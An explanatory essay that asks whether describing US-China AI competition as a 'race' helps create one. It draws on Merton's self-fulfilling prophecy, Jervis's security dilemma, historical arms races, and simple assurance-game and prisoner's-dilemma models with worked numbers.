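# Does talk of an AI race create the race? Self-fulfilling narratives and the security dilemma between the United States and China

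## What are a security dilemma and a self-fulfilling prophecy?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and politicians, executives and journalists often describe their efforts as a race that one country will win and the other will lose. Some scholars think this "race narrative" helps create the competition it describes, because each government hears the other's talk of winning as a threat and speeds up, which gives the other a reason to speed up too. Others reply that the competition comes from what the two governments want and do, and that it would be much the same if nobody had ever used the word "race".

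Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If both claims are right, the American belief is false for now, but people who act on it could make it true.

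This argument combines two older ideas, one from sociology and one from international relations. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. A security dilemma is the position of governments that arm against each other although neither wants a fight. People often confuse the two, though either can occur without the other.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

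The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, started from a remark by his older colleague W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton illustrated this with an invented bank that is solvent and liquid in 1932. One Wednesday, factory workers crowd the tellers' windows because of a rumour that the bank is failing. Each depositor who believes the rumour tries to withdraw his savings, and the queue frightens others into joining it. Because no bank can pay everyone at once, the bank is insolvent by the end of Thursday.

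To be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief has to be false when people first hold it, and people have to make it true by acting on it. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been accurate from the start, even though it led to a run. The two cases look alike afterwards. As Merton points out, whoever spread the rumour will cite the ruined bank as proof that he was right from the beginning.

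Michael Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must fail to see their own part in the outcome. In a bank run, the depositors blame the bank's finances rather than their own withdrawals. Biggs also warns against applying the idea to every false belief that has real effects. The effects must make the belief come true, and he concedes that this is very hard to demonstrate.

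Some Cold War examples come close to being self-fulfilling prophecies but don't quite fit. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pressed for a crash programme to catch up. A 1961 American intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty on the American side. The false belief had large effects, but the American build-up did not create a Soviet lead, so the belief never came true.

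The atomic bomb is a closer case. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build one feared that Germany would build one first, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The scientists' work instead helped start a race with the Soviet Union, which stole American secrets and built its own bomb sooner than it otherwise could have. Their belief about Germany was false but reasonable, and the article adds that they were right to press ahead given what they knew in 1942.

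Merton gives war as an example. Suppose the representatives of two nations become convinced that war between them is "inevitable". They grow estranged, each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and stockpiles rise. In the end, Merton writes, the expectation of war "helps" bring it about. He does not claim that the expectation is enough by itself.

A prediction can also change people's behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, though it is now more often called a self-defeating prophecy. If the rumour about the bank had led the government to guarantee every deposit, depositors could have left their money there and the rumour would have seemed wrong. A public warning that two countries are sliding into an arms race could push both to arm faster or frighten both into talks.

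Merton thought that people could break the circle only by giving up the belief that started it, and that they would not do so easily. His main subject was racial prejudice in America, and he doubted that information campaigns could cure it, because false ideas do not disappear just because people are shown the truth. The same doubt applies to trying to end an AI race by asking officials to describe it differently.

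### The security dilemma

Depositors run on a bank because it cannot pay them all. Merton's sketch of the two nations gives no similar reason why a government should fear another government's defensive preparations.

Scholars of international relations trace the security dilemma to the lack of any authority above governments that could protect them from one another. John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", described the result in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a common ruler worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves from the power of others. This makes their neighbours less safe, so the neighbours prepare for the worst, and what Herz called a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at the same time and spoke of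 "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes's picture of life without government. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen ever overcoming this mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed.

The best-known statement of the security dilemma comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), who wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". A householder can usually protect himself without threatening his neighbours, for example by putting bars on his windows. But a navy strong enough to keep a country's own shipping lanes open is also strong enough to raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. Other states can't rely on a government's peaceful intentions, because leaders cannot bind their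 successors, who will inherit the same weapons.

Jervis adds that officials who know their own arms are defensive tend to assume that the rival knows it too, which makes the dilemma worse. They see no honest reason for the rival to object, so they treat its objections as evidence of bad intent. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By that reasoning, any Soviet protest was an admission of aggressive intent. When both sides reason this way, each responds to the other's defensive steps as if they were hostile, and the result is a spiral.

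### When the dilemma is severe

The strength of the security dilemma varies over time. According to Jervis, it depends on two variables, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking force. If one government spends an extra $10 billion, its rival can restore its own safety with $5 billion, the first can answer that with $2.5 billion, and each further response is smaller. If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, each round of spending is larger, rising from $10 billion to $15 billion to $22.5 billion. An advantage for attack also rewards whoever strikes first, so even a government that wants only to keep what it has may feel driven to start a war.

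The other variable is whether rivals can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fortress can't be moved into a neighbour's territory, while mobile heavy guns are especially useful for attacking fortresses. When governments can see the difference, one that wants only safety can buy fortresses, and others can recognise its aims from what it buys. An aggressor that orders the guns gives them warning. The distinction is never perfectly clear, because fortifications can also help an aggressor. Hitler built them, and his foreign minister explained in 1936 that they would keep France out of Germany and so change the calculations of the countries to the east.

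Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; arms purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

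Jervis thinks that most periods of history resemble the top right-hand cell, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, largely because its leaders misjudged their military technology. They remembered Bismarck's short, easy victories and expected the next war to go the same way, but trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if they had understood this, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. The severity of a security dilemma therefore depends on what governments believe about their weapons as well as on the weapons themselves, so talk could affect it.

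Analysts disagree about where AI belongs in this table. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to take over the world, a greater first-mover advantage than the generals of 1914 imagined. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so a government would struggle to tell what its rival was preparing. On those assumptions, AI belongs in the doubly dangerous cell. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If these sceptics are right, a government that races because it believes the first mover will take everything could be overestimating the advantage of moving first, as the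 generals did in 1914.

### Spirals, deterrence and the Anglo-German naval race

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how rivalries go wrong. In the spiral model, as Charles Glaser summarises it in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, states that seek only security can still drive each other into competition. Firmness then provokes the other side, so the remedy is to reassure it. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so the remedy is to stand firm because softness invites attack.

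Each remedy does harm when the other diagnosis is correct. British leaders between the wars saw the First World War partly as an avoidable misunderstanding, so they were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis observes that their policy suited a Germany that was content with its place, but against the Germany that existed it "helped destroy Europe". France took a much harder line towards Germany in the 1920s and may have made the opposite mistake, provoking hostility that it could have avoided.

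The facts often don't make clear which model applies, as the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, British officials objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that if Germany ever won command of the sea, its army could conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. In this view, Germany did not need the ships for defense, building them revealed its aims, and Britain had to stay ahead.

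Germany saw the situation differently. Britain depended on imports and needed a navy that could prevent a blockade, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and stop German trade in any quarrel between the two countries, whether or not anyone in London planned to do so. A German fleet was a way to reduce that threat. Jervis calls the British position "half correct" because the German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

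Studying the ships more closely would not have shown which of these readings was right, because navies, according to Jervis, are among the forces that are hard to class as offensive or defensive. Germany would be expected to enlarge its fleet whether it was a nervous trading nation or a power that meant to end Britain's naval dominance, so each new round of building could confirm what both sides already thought.

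Jervis writes that Britain and Germany were in many respects natural allies, but he attributes much of their enmity to Germany's "ill-chosen policy" rather than to misunderstanding alone. One part of his theory also fits the naval race poorly. Mines, submarines and coastal fortifications meant that neither fleet could gain by attacking first, and in 1914 both prepared to defend themselves. The pressure to strike early came from the armies. Two countries can therefore compete in arms for years without any incentive to attack first.

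The wider dispute about Germany's motives in 1914 remains open. One school holds that Germany made a ruthless grasp for world power. Butterfield rejected this and, as a Mises Institute column recounts, stressed Germany's justified fear of a growing Russia. Jervis suspects that this is partly a false choice. German leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so war looked to them like the best way both to gain territory and to avoid decline.

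### Security seekers and expansionist states

The two models differ over what kind of state the rival is. A security seeker would restrain itself if it were confident that its rival would too. An expansionist state, which scholars often call a "greedy state", would exploit a rival's restraint even if it felt perfectly safe. In the strict sense, a security dilemma requires a security seeker on each side. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) illustrates why by imagining that each government could read the other's motives or archives. Two security seekers would find that they had little to fight about, and much of the conflict would end. But if the British government had known Hitler's motives in 1936, it would have armed faster.

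Similarly, the belief that a rival is out to win is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if it is false at the start. But the security dilemma can operate without any false belief. A government that sees a one-in-five chance that its rival is hostile may be judging the odds correctly and may still arm, because the consequences of wrongly trusting the rival would be so serious. The prophecy begins when people start to act on the claim that "they are racing" when it is only true that "they may be racing".

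The two types of state are harder to tell apart than to define. Jervis writes that behaviour alone rarely shows which type a state is, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. No state fits either type perfectly. Almost all will improve their position at a neighbour's expense when they can do so easily and safely, so the expansionist differs in being willing to take large risks. Even that willingness is easy to misjudge. Western leaders took the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would take large risks to extend communist rule, but he seems to have approved it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist.

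Whether a move counts as defensive or offensive can also depend on how far back one traces the motive. The Soviet missiles that Nikita Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 look defensive at first, as protection for Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later research indicates that he wanted them to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which makes them offensive. But his concern about Berlin was itself defensive, because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and prop up East Germany.

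Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which good motives on both sides would not help. Both governments would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but shifts in power, new technology or their own demands for security make that bargain impossible. In the simplest version, two countries each feel safe only with the larger army. If American and Chinese leaders each felt safe only with the more capable AI, they would be in the same position, and it would make little difference whether either called it a race.

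## What is the claim that talk of an AI race creates one, and who makes it?

People who say that talk of an AI race helps to create one don't always mean the same race. American officials and executives have used the word for at least three contests, over economic leadership, military advantage, and a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. A government that thinks it is losing markets has much less reason to panic than one that expects to be subjugated, so the claim is more plausible for talk of a decisive strategic advantage than for talk of economic leadership.

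### Markets, armies and world domination

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about economic leadership. It opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, explained winning in terms of market share, saying it means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive imminently was "a distraction". AGI means AI that could do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. The plan's main measures fit this outlook: fewer regulations, faster construction of AI infrastructure and wide adoption of American technology. The plan also has a military component, urging the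 Department of Defense to buy more AI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, criticizes the plan for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

Alexandr Wang made the military case while he ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. He told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that whichever country best integrates new technology into "war-fighting" wins. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". A lead matters a great deal in this kind of contest, but the country that is behind still has its army and its nuclear weapons.

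In a race for a decisive strategic advantage, it might not be able to rely on either. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The comparison is awkward because a mistaken belief about Germany motivated the original project.

The best-known argument for such a sprint is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes its main steps. AI that can do AI research would speed up progress so much that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". The leader could then build weapons that overwhelm even a nuclear-armed rival, partly because robot factories could produce thousands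 of interceptors for each incoming missile. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to stay well ahead, which he thought would also give it time to make the technology safe. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on the technology.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China not attacking while it still can, and on an American government choosing to use part of its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

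Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", and did not claim that China was already sprinting. His argument rests on a forecast about China, which is harder to disprove than a description.

These three kinds of race can lead to similar policies. Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has done much to develop the case against race talk. He observes that people who regard superintelligence as a fantasy may still support some of the same measures as those who expect it soon, because they want their country to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology. A foreign government would then struggle to tell from the measures alone which race the Americans thought they were in.

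### How the argument developed

Ó hÉigeartaigh's first contribution was *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a paper with his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave. In it they considered the risks of the "AI race narrative" as well as those of "an actual competitive race". The risks they name include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Race talk can do harm even when nobody is racing, because a laboratory that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it may skip safety tests.

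Other writers questioned the phrase "arms race" at about the same time. The references in *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric from Georgetown University's CSET, include Elsa Kania's "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race" (2018) and Heather Roff's "The Frame Problem: The AI 'Arms Race' Isn't One" (2019). Roff's title disputes the label's accuracy. The self-fulfilling claim also requires that the label help cause a race, and a label can be inaccurate without causing anything.

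The defence analyst Paul Scharre took that step in *Killer Apps*, a 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that the real danger for each country was less that it would fall behind than that "the perception of a race" would lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems. His argument is close to Merton's bank run, because each government hurries in the expectation that the others will, and together they make that expectation true.

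Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that AI companies and their investors stressed the Chinese threat to win over American security officials and regulators, but that the Chinese government, though not their intended audience, could hear them too. If it believed their claim that a country left behind in AI would be permanently subject to the leader's values and interests, it would have good reason to catch up by any means available. If it could not catch up, it would have a reason to stop AI development altogether, and Werner fears that it might do this by seizing Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

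Werner's account differs from Jervis's spiral, which depends on misreading the rival. China could read American intentions correctly and still start to race, because the Americans would have persuaded it that the prize was worth racing for. A more convincing public case for racing would therefore be more dangerous. But Werner's argument is conditional, and she does not show that Chinese leaders have accepted the premise. She also does not object to competition as such. She believes AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, and says companies might reasonably raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed and Washington were lagging. In 2024 she thought China was about a year behind.

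A self-fulfilling prophecy has to start as a false belief, and none of these arguments establishes that the belief in a race did. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes that claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an essay that circulated by 2025 and appeared in a 2026 collection. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world started out as a fiction and "in significant regards remains" one. He argues that nobody can race alone and that the stronger forms of the story come almost entirely from the West. He does find it plausible, though, that AI will one day allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

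One episode in the Transformer article supports him. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman may have believed the claim, but such a prophecy can fulfil itself even if the person spreading it doesn't believe it, as long as the audience acts on it.

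Rendall and colleagues add the link to the security dilemma. They argue that even if China is not racing now, it "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold". They cite only Werner's essay for this sentence, and they rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh for the American origins of the race narrative. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the writer of the Transformer article both co-wrote *When the chips are down*, the 2026 study of technology companies' influence that the article draws on. The claim therefore has fewer independent sources than there are publications making it.

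### Is there already a race?

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks there are "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, repeats Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about rhetoric but holds that in practice a race "has long since established itself". If so, race talk could still make matters worse, but it would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the race it describes would already exist.

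Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh took a middle position in 2018. They wrote that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", because companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, also takes a middle position. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from her project, she accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI. But she calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism", in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The two statements are compatible if talk changes the form of the competition rather than starting it. She says that leaders who believe in a finish line but don't know where it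 is will refuse to slow down or help anyone else.

In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre disputed the idea of a spending arms race because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He thinks the real competition is over which country's organisations can adopt the technology successfully.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, agrees that people are racing but argues that the situation may not be an arms race, because "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". On this view, the racers are mistaken about the value of the prize rather than about their rival, much as the generals of 1914 were mistaken about the value of attacking first.

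Rendall and colleagues, along with Ó hÉigeartaigh, come closest to saying that there is no race. They find it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government that is racing. But they mean a race to superintelligence. China could compete hard for markets and military advantage without joining that race, so their doubts and Ferguson's claim of a superpower race may both be right.

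Even when it is clear which race is meant, timing makes the claim hard to test. Evidence that China is not sprinting in 2026 does not refute Aschenbrenner, who predicted that it would mobilise later. If China began a sprint in 2028, for example, he could say he had foreseen it, and his critics could say that people like him had caused it. The outcome alone would not show who was right, as with Merton's ruined bank.

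The timing is also a problem for the critics. Rendall and colleagues cite the Commission's 2024 report as an example of American race talk, yet two years later they still see no clear sign of a Chinese sprint. Perhaps the effect is slow, or Chinese leaders don't believe what Americans say about the prize. Race talk may also influence a rival government less than the argument assumes.

### Do the words do the harm, or the policies?

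Scharre argues that believing there is a race is itself harmful, because it makes people hurry. Werner also starts with talk, but much of the escalation she describes consists of actions, especially American restrictions on chip exports and China's response to them. She connects the talk to the actions through "securitisation", a term from international relations for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. This works only if the audience accepts that the threat is real. The talk then makes a policy possible, and the rival reacts to that policy.

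Ó hÉigeartaigh focuses more on what the narrative justifies at home. He argues that Westerners increasingly use it to defend progress at all costs, including policies that favour AI companies over everyone else. That could do serious damage, but it would not by itself be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Biggs's strict sense. American companies could cut corners for years because they wrongly believed that China was sprinting, and their belief would stay false unless China began to sprint.

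If talk of an AI race does harm directly, leaders could reduce the harm by speaking differently. If the harm comes through policies, speaking differently helps only where the policy depended on that talk. An official who would have restricted chip sales anyway, for ordinary military reasons, would provoke much the same reaction in Beijing without ever mentioning a race.

Transformer reports one case in which the words themselves seem to have mattered. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings there pointed to its first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This single, second-hand remark does not show that any Chinese policy changed. But it suggests that race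 talk could have an effect without frightening China's leaders, by weakening people there who want the country to be cautious.

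## When can belief in a race turn two cautious states into racers?

Even a state that only wants security may race, because it has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. A simple game shows how much trust it needs to choose restraint. Suppose the United States and China each choose once, simultaneously, between restraint and racing. The values they place on the outcomes below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

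| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Each government does best when both hold back, so neither wants to exploit the other. But a government that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, because in either case neither government gains by changing course alone.

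Let p be the probability one government assigns to the other holding back. Restraint is worth 4 to it if the other holds back and 0 if the other races, for an average of 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the other holds back and 2 if the other races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p has to exceed 2/3. At p = 0.75, restraint is worth 3.0 and racing 2.75, but at p = 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6.

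The threshold is well above one half because one mistake loses more points than the other. A government loses 1 point if it races against a rival that would have held back, but 2 points if it holds back against a rival that races. So racing can be the better choice even when a government thinks its rival will probably hold back.

### Losing trust in the rival

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defined this kind of trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation (as reported in Wheeler 2008). A state that trusts a rival in this sense believes that the rival is a security seeker.

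Assume for now that security seekers hold back and expansionist states race, so that p is the chance that the rival is a security seeker. China puts p at 0.75. Then an American president says that the United States must win the AI race. Suppose 30 per cent of security seekers and 60 per cent of expansionist states make such statements. Out of 1,000 governments that look like the American one, 750 are security seekers, and 225 of them make the statement. The other 250 are expansionist, and 150 of them make it. So 225 of the 375 governments that make the statement are security seekers, or 60 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The president's statement has lowered p from 0.75 to 0.6, which changes China's best choice from restraint to racing.

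If both kinds of government talk this way equally often, China learns nothing from the statement and p stays at 0.75. This is the usual worry about cheap talk, meaning statements that any kind of state could make because they carry no penalty for the speaker. For p to fall below 2/3, the statement must be more than one and a half times as common among expansionist states as among cautious ones. If China had started at 0.9, even a statement twice as common among expansionist states would lower p only to 0.82, and China would still hold back. A single hawkish remark therefore matters most between governments whose trust is already near the threshold.

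If the president could have made the statement and doesn't, p rises from 0.75 to 0.84. A listener who knows how often each type of state makes the statement loses trust on hearing it and gains trust on not hearing it, so on average trust doesn't change. Race talk lowers trust on average only if the listener misjudges how often security seekers talk this way, which is an easy mistake to make about a foreign country. American executives and officials may invoke a race to win contracts or budgets. If this makes the statement as common among security seekers as among expansionist states, Beijing should ignore it. A Chinese official who still assumes that security seekers make it 30 per cent of the time will recommend racing, even if the speaker only wanted a contract or a bigger budget.

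If the American government was in fact a security seeker, it now has to race as well, because once it expects China to race, restraint is worth 0 to it and racing is worth 2.

A state may still race even if it trusts its rival's motives. Jervis points out that in a stag hunt, a hunter who says he suspects another of planning to desert makes the others more likely to fear that he will desert too, and so to desert first. Similarly, an American official who says that China is racing reveals that he expects China to race, and anyone who expects that has a reason to race. Chinese leaders could therefore be certain that the United States wants only safety and still conclude that it will race.

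In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) describe the general result that if each side thinks it likely enough that the other is a "bad type" that always chooses conflict, both choose conflict, even though both might have preferred peace. They also find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict.

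Kydd's work supports critics of race talk less than this example might suggest. His 1997 article *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* showed that an arms build-up can make a rival more fearful without the psychological bias that other scholars often blamed. But a build-up costs money and a speech does not, so a speech should usually worry a rational rival less. Kydd also argues that although trustworthy states sometimes end up in conflict, seeing a conflict should increase an observer's suspicion that the states in it are untrustworthy. He thinks most of the mistrust in the Cold War was reasonable because the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. In the example above, 40 per cent of the governments that make the hawkish statement are expansionist, and China would be right to race against those.

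### Raising the value of the prize

Race talk can also change what a government thinks it would gain by winning. If Chinese leaders believe that the winner takes all, the value of racing against a rival that holds back might rise from 3 to 5. Restraint is still worth 4p, but racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at any level of trust. Even if China were certain that the United States would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraint. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, although both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

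In a true prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference. Both governments will race whatever is said, so hawkish speeches do no harm, and if one side believably promised restraint, the other would take advantage of it. People who think the AI race is driven by interests and very little by rhetoric are in effect claiming that the value of winning has always been 5. Their critics have to show that the value is closer to 3 and that talk has made it look like 5.

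A smaller change can be enough. If the value of racing alone rises only to 3.5, the game is still an assurance game, but the trust a government needs in order to hold back rises from 2/3 to 0.8. A government whose trust is 0.75 used to hold back and will now race, even though its opinion of its rival hasn't changed. Only one government has to believe in the larger prize. If China believes in it and the United States does not, China will race, and the United States will race because it expects China to.

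In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use almost the same table to set out the argument for racing, which they reject. Their payoffs are also 4, 3, 2 and 0, but they give the 4 to a country that races alone and the 3 to mutual restraint. They say only the order matters. Supporters of racing rank sole victory first because they expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would, and argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser.

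Fear of losing has a different effect from hope of winning. If talk of subjugation lowers the value of restraint against a racer from 0 to −2 in the original table, the trust required again rises to 0.8. But a government that is certain its rival will hold back still prefers to hold back, however terrible losing becomes. Fear of losing can therefore make the trust required very high, but it can't produce a prisoner's dilemma.

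Jervis thinks this fear is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. He cites the American debate over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead. Supporters replied that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Jervis also found a case in which planners did not consider mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum on a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, but not if neither did. It favoured building. Officials who take an AI race for granted may make the same omission. If they leave out the top left-hand cell of the table, where both states hold back, racing looks like the better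 choice at any level of trust.

### Doubt about which game it is

Governments may not know whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study two countries in this position. Which game they are in depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and each country gets a slightly inaccurate reading of that. A country whose reading favours attack strongly enough is sure that it faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. Acharya and Ramsay prove that, under certain conditions, countries whose readings favour defence race too, even when both are certain that they are in an assurance game.

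The numbers above meet their conditions. The proof starts by assuming that countries hold back when their readings are good enough, so there is a worst reading at which a country still does so. In the simplest case, a country with that reading thinks there is an even chance that its rival's reading is worse, and a rival with a worse reading will race. The country therefore puts the chance that its rival holds back at one half at most. It needs that chance to be two thirds before it will hold back itself, so it races after all. The same argument then applies to the next reading up, and to every one above it.

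Letting the countries talk first often does not help. If only one of them can speak, and it has a finite list of messages, the outcome does not change. Acharya and Ramsay contrast this with earlier work by Baliga and Sjöström, who found that cheap talk can make cooperation more likely when governments are unsure about each other's costs of arming. For AI, this suggests that talk that casts doubt on the size of the prize could do damage that later reassurances would not repair.

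The result is not a forecast, though. Taken literally, it rules out restraint wherever there is a trace of this kind of doubt, yet rival governments have signed nuclear arms control agreements despite a good deal of it. Acharya and Ramsay themselves treat the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions.

### Models of the AI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, applies the same reasoning to AI. In its model, two identical countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either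 accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game structured like the assurance game. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities, but invented numbers show how the condition works. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, both countries race. If c is 3, mutual caution is stable provided that each country thinks the chance of the other being cautious is greater than the gain divided by c, which is again 2/3.

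So the report shows what would make the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but not, despite its title, that it is one. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments have the same information and see the gains and dangers in the same way, so the model cannot include a false belief about a rival. And they assume that one country's acceleration is enough to create the full danger. Joining a rival that has already accelerated therefore adds no danger, which makes racing look more attractive than it would if a second racer increased the risk. They list both assumptions as limitations.

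In another version of their game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI probably won't arrive for many rounds, those returns matter more than the final prize. Restraint can then last even where a single choice would have been a prisoner's dilemma, as long as a country earns more before AGI from mutual caution than from accelerating alone. That condition may be hard to meet, since accelerating alone usually looks profitable. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, restraint can last as long as mutual caution earns them more than mutual acceleration. In both cases, a belief that AGI is imminent makes restraint harder to sustain, so talk of short timelines could push governments towards racing even if they thought no worse of each other.

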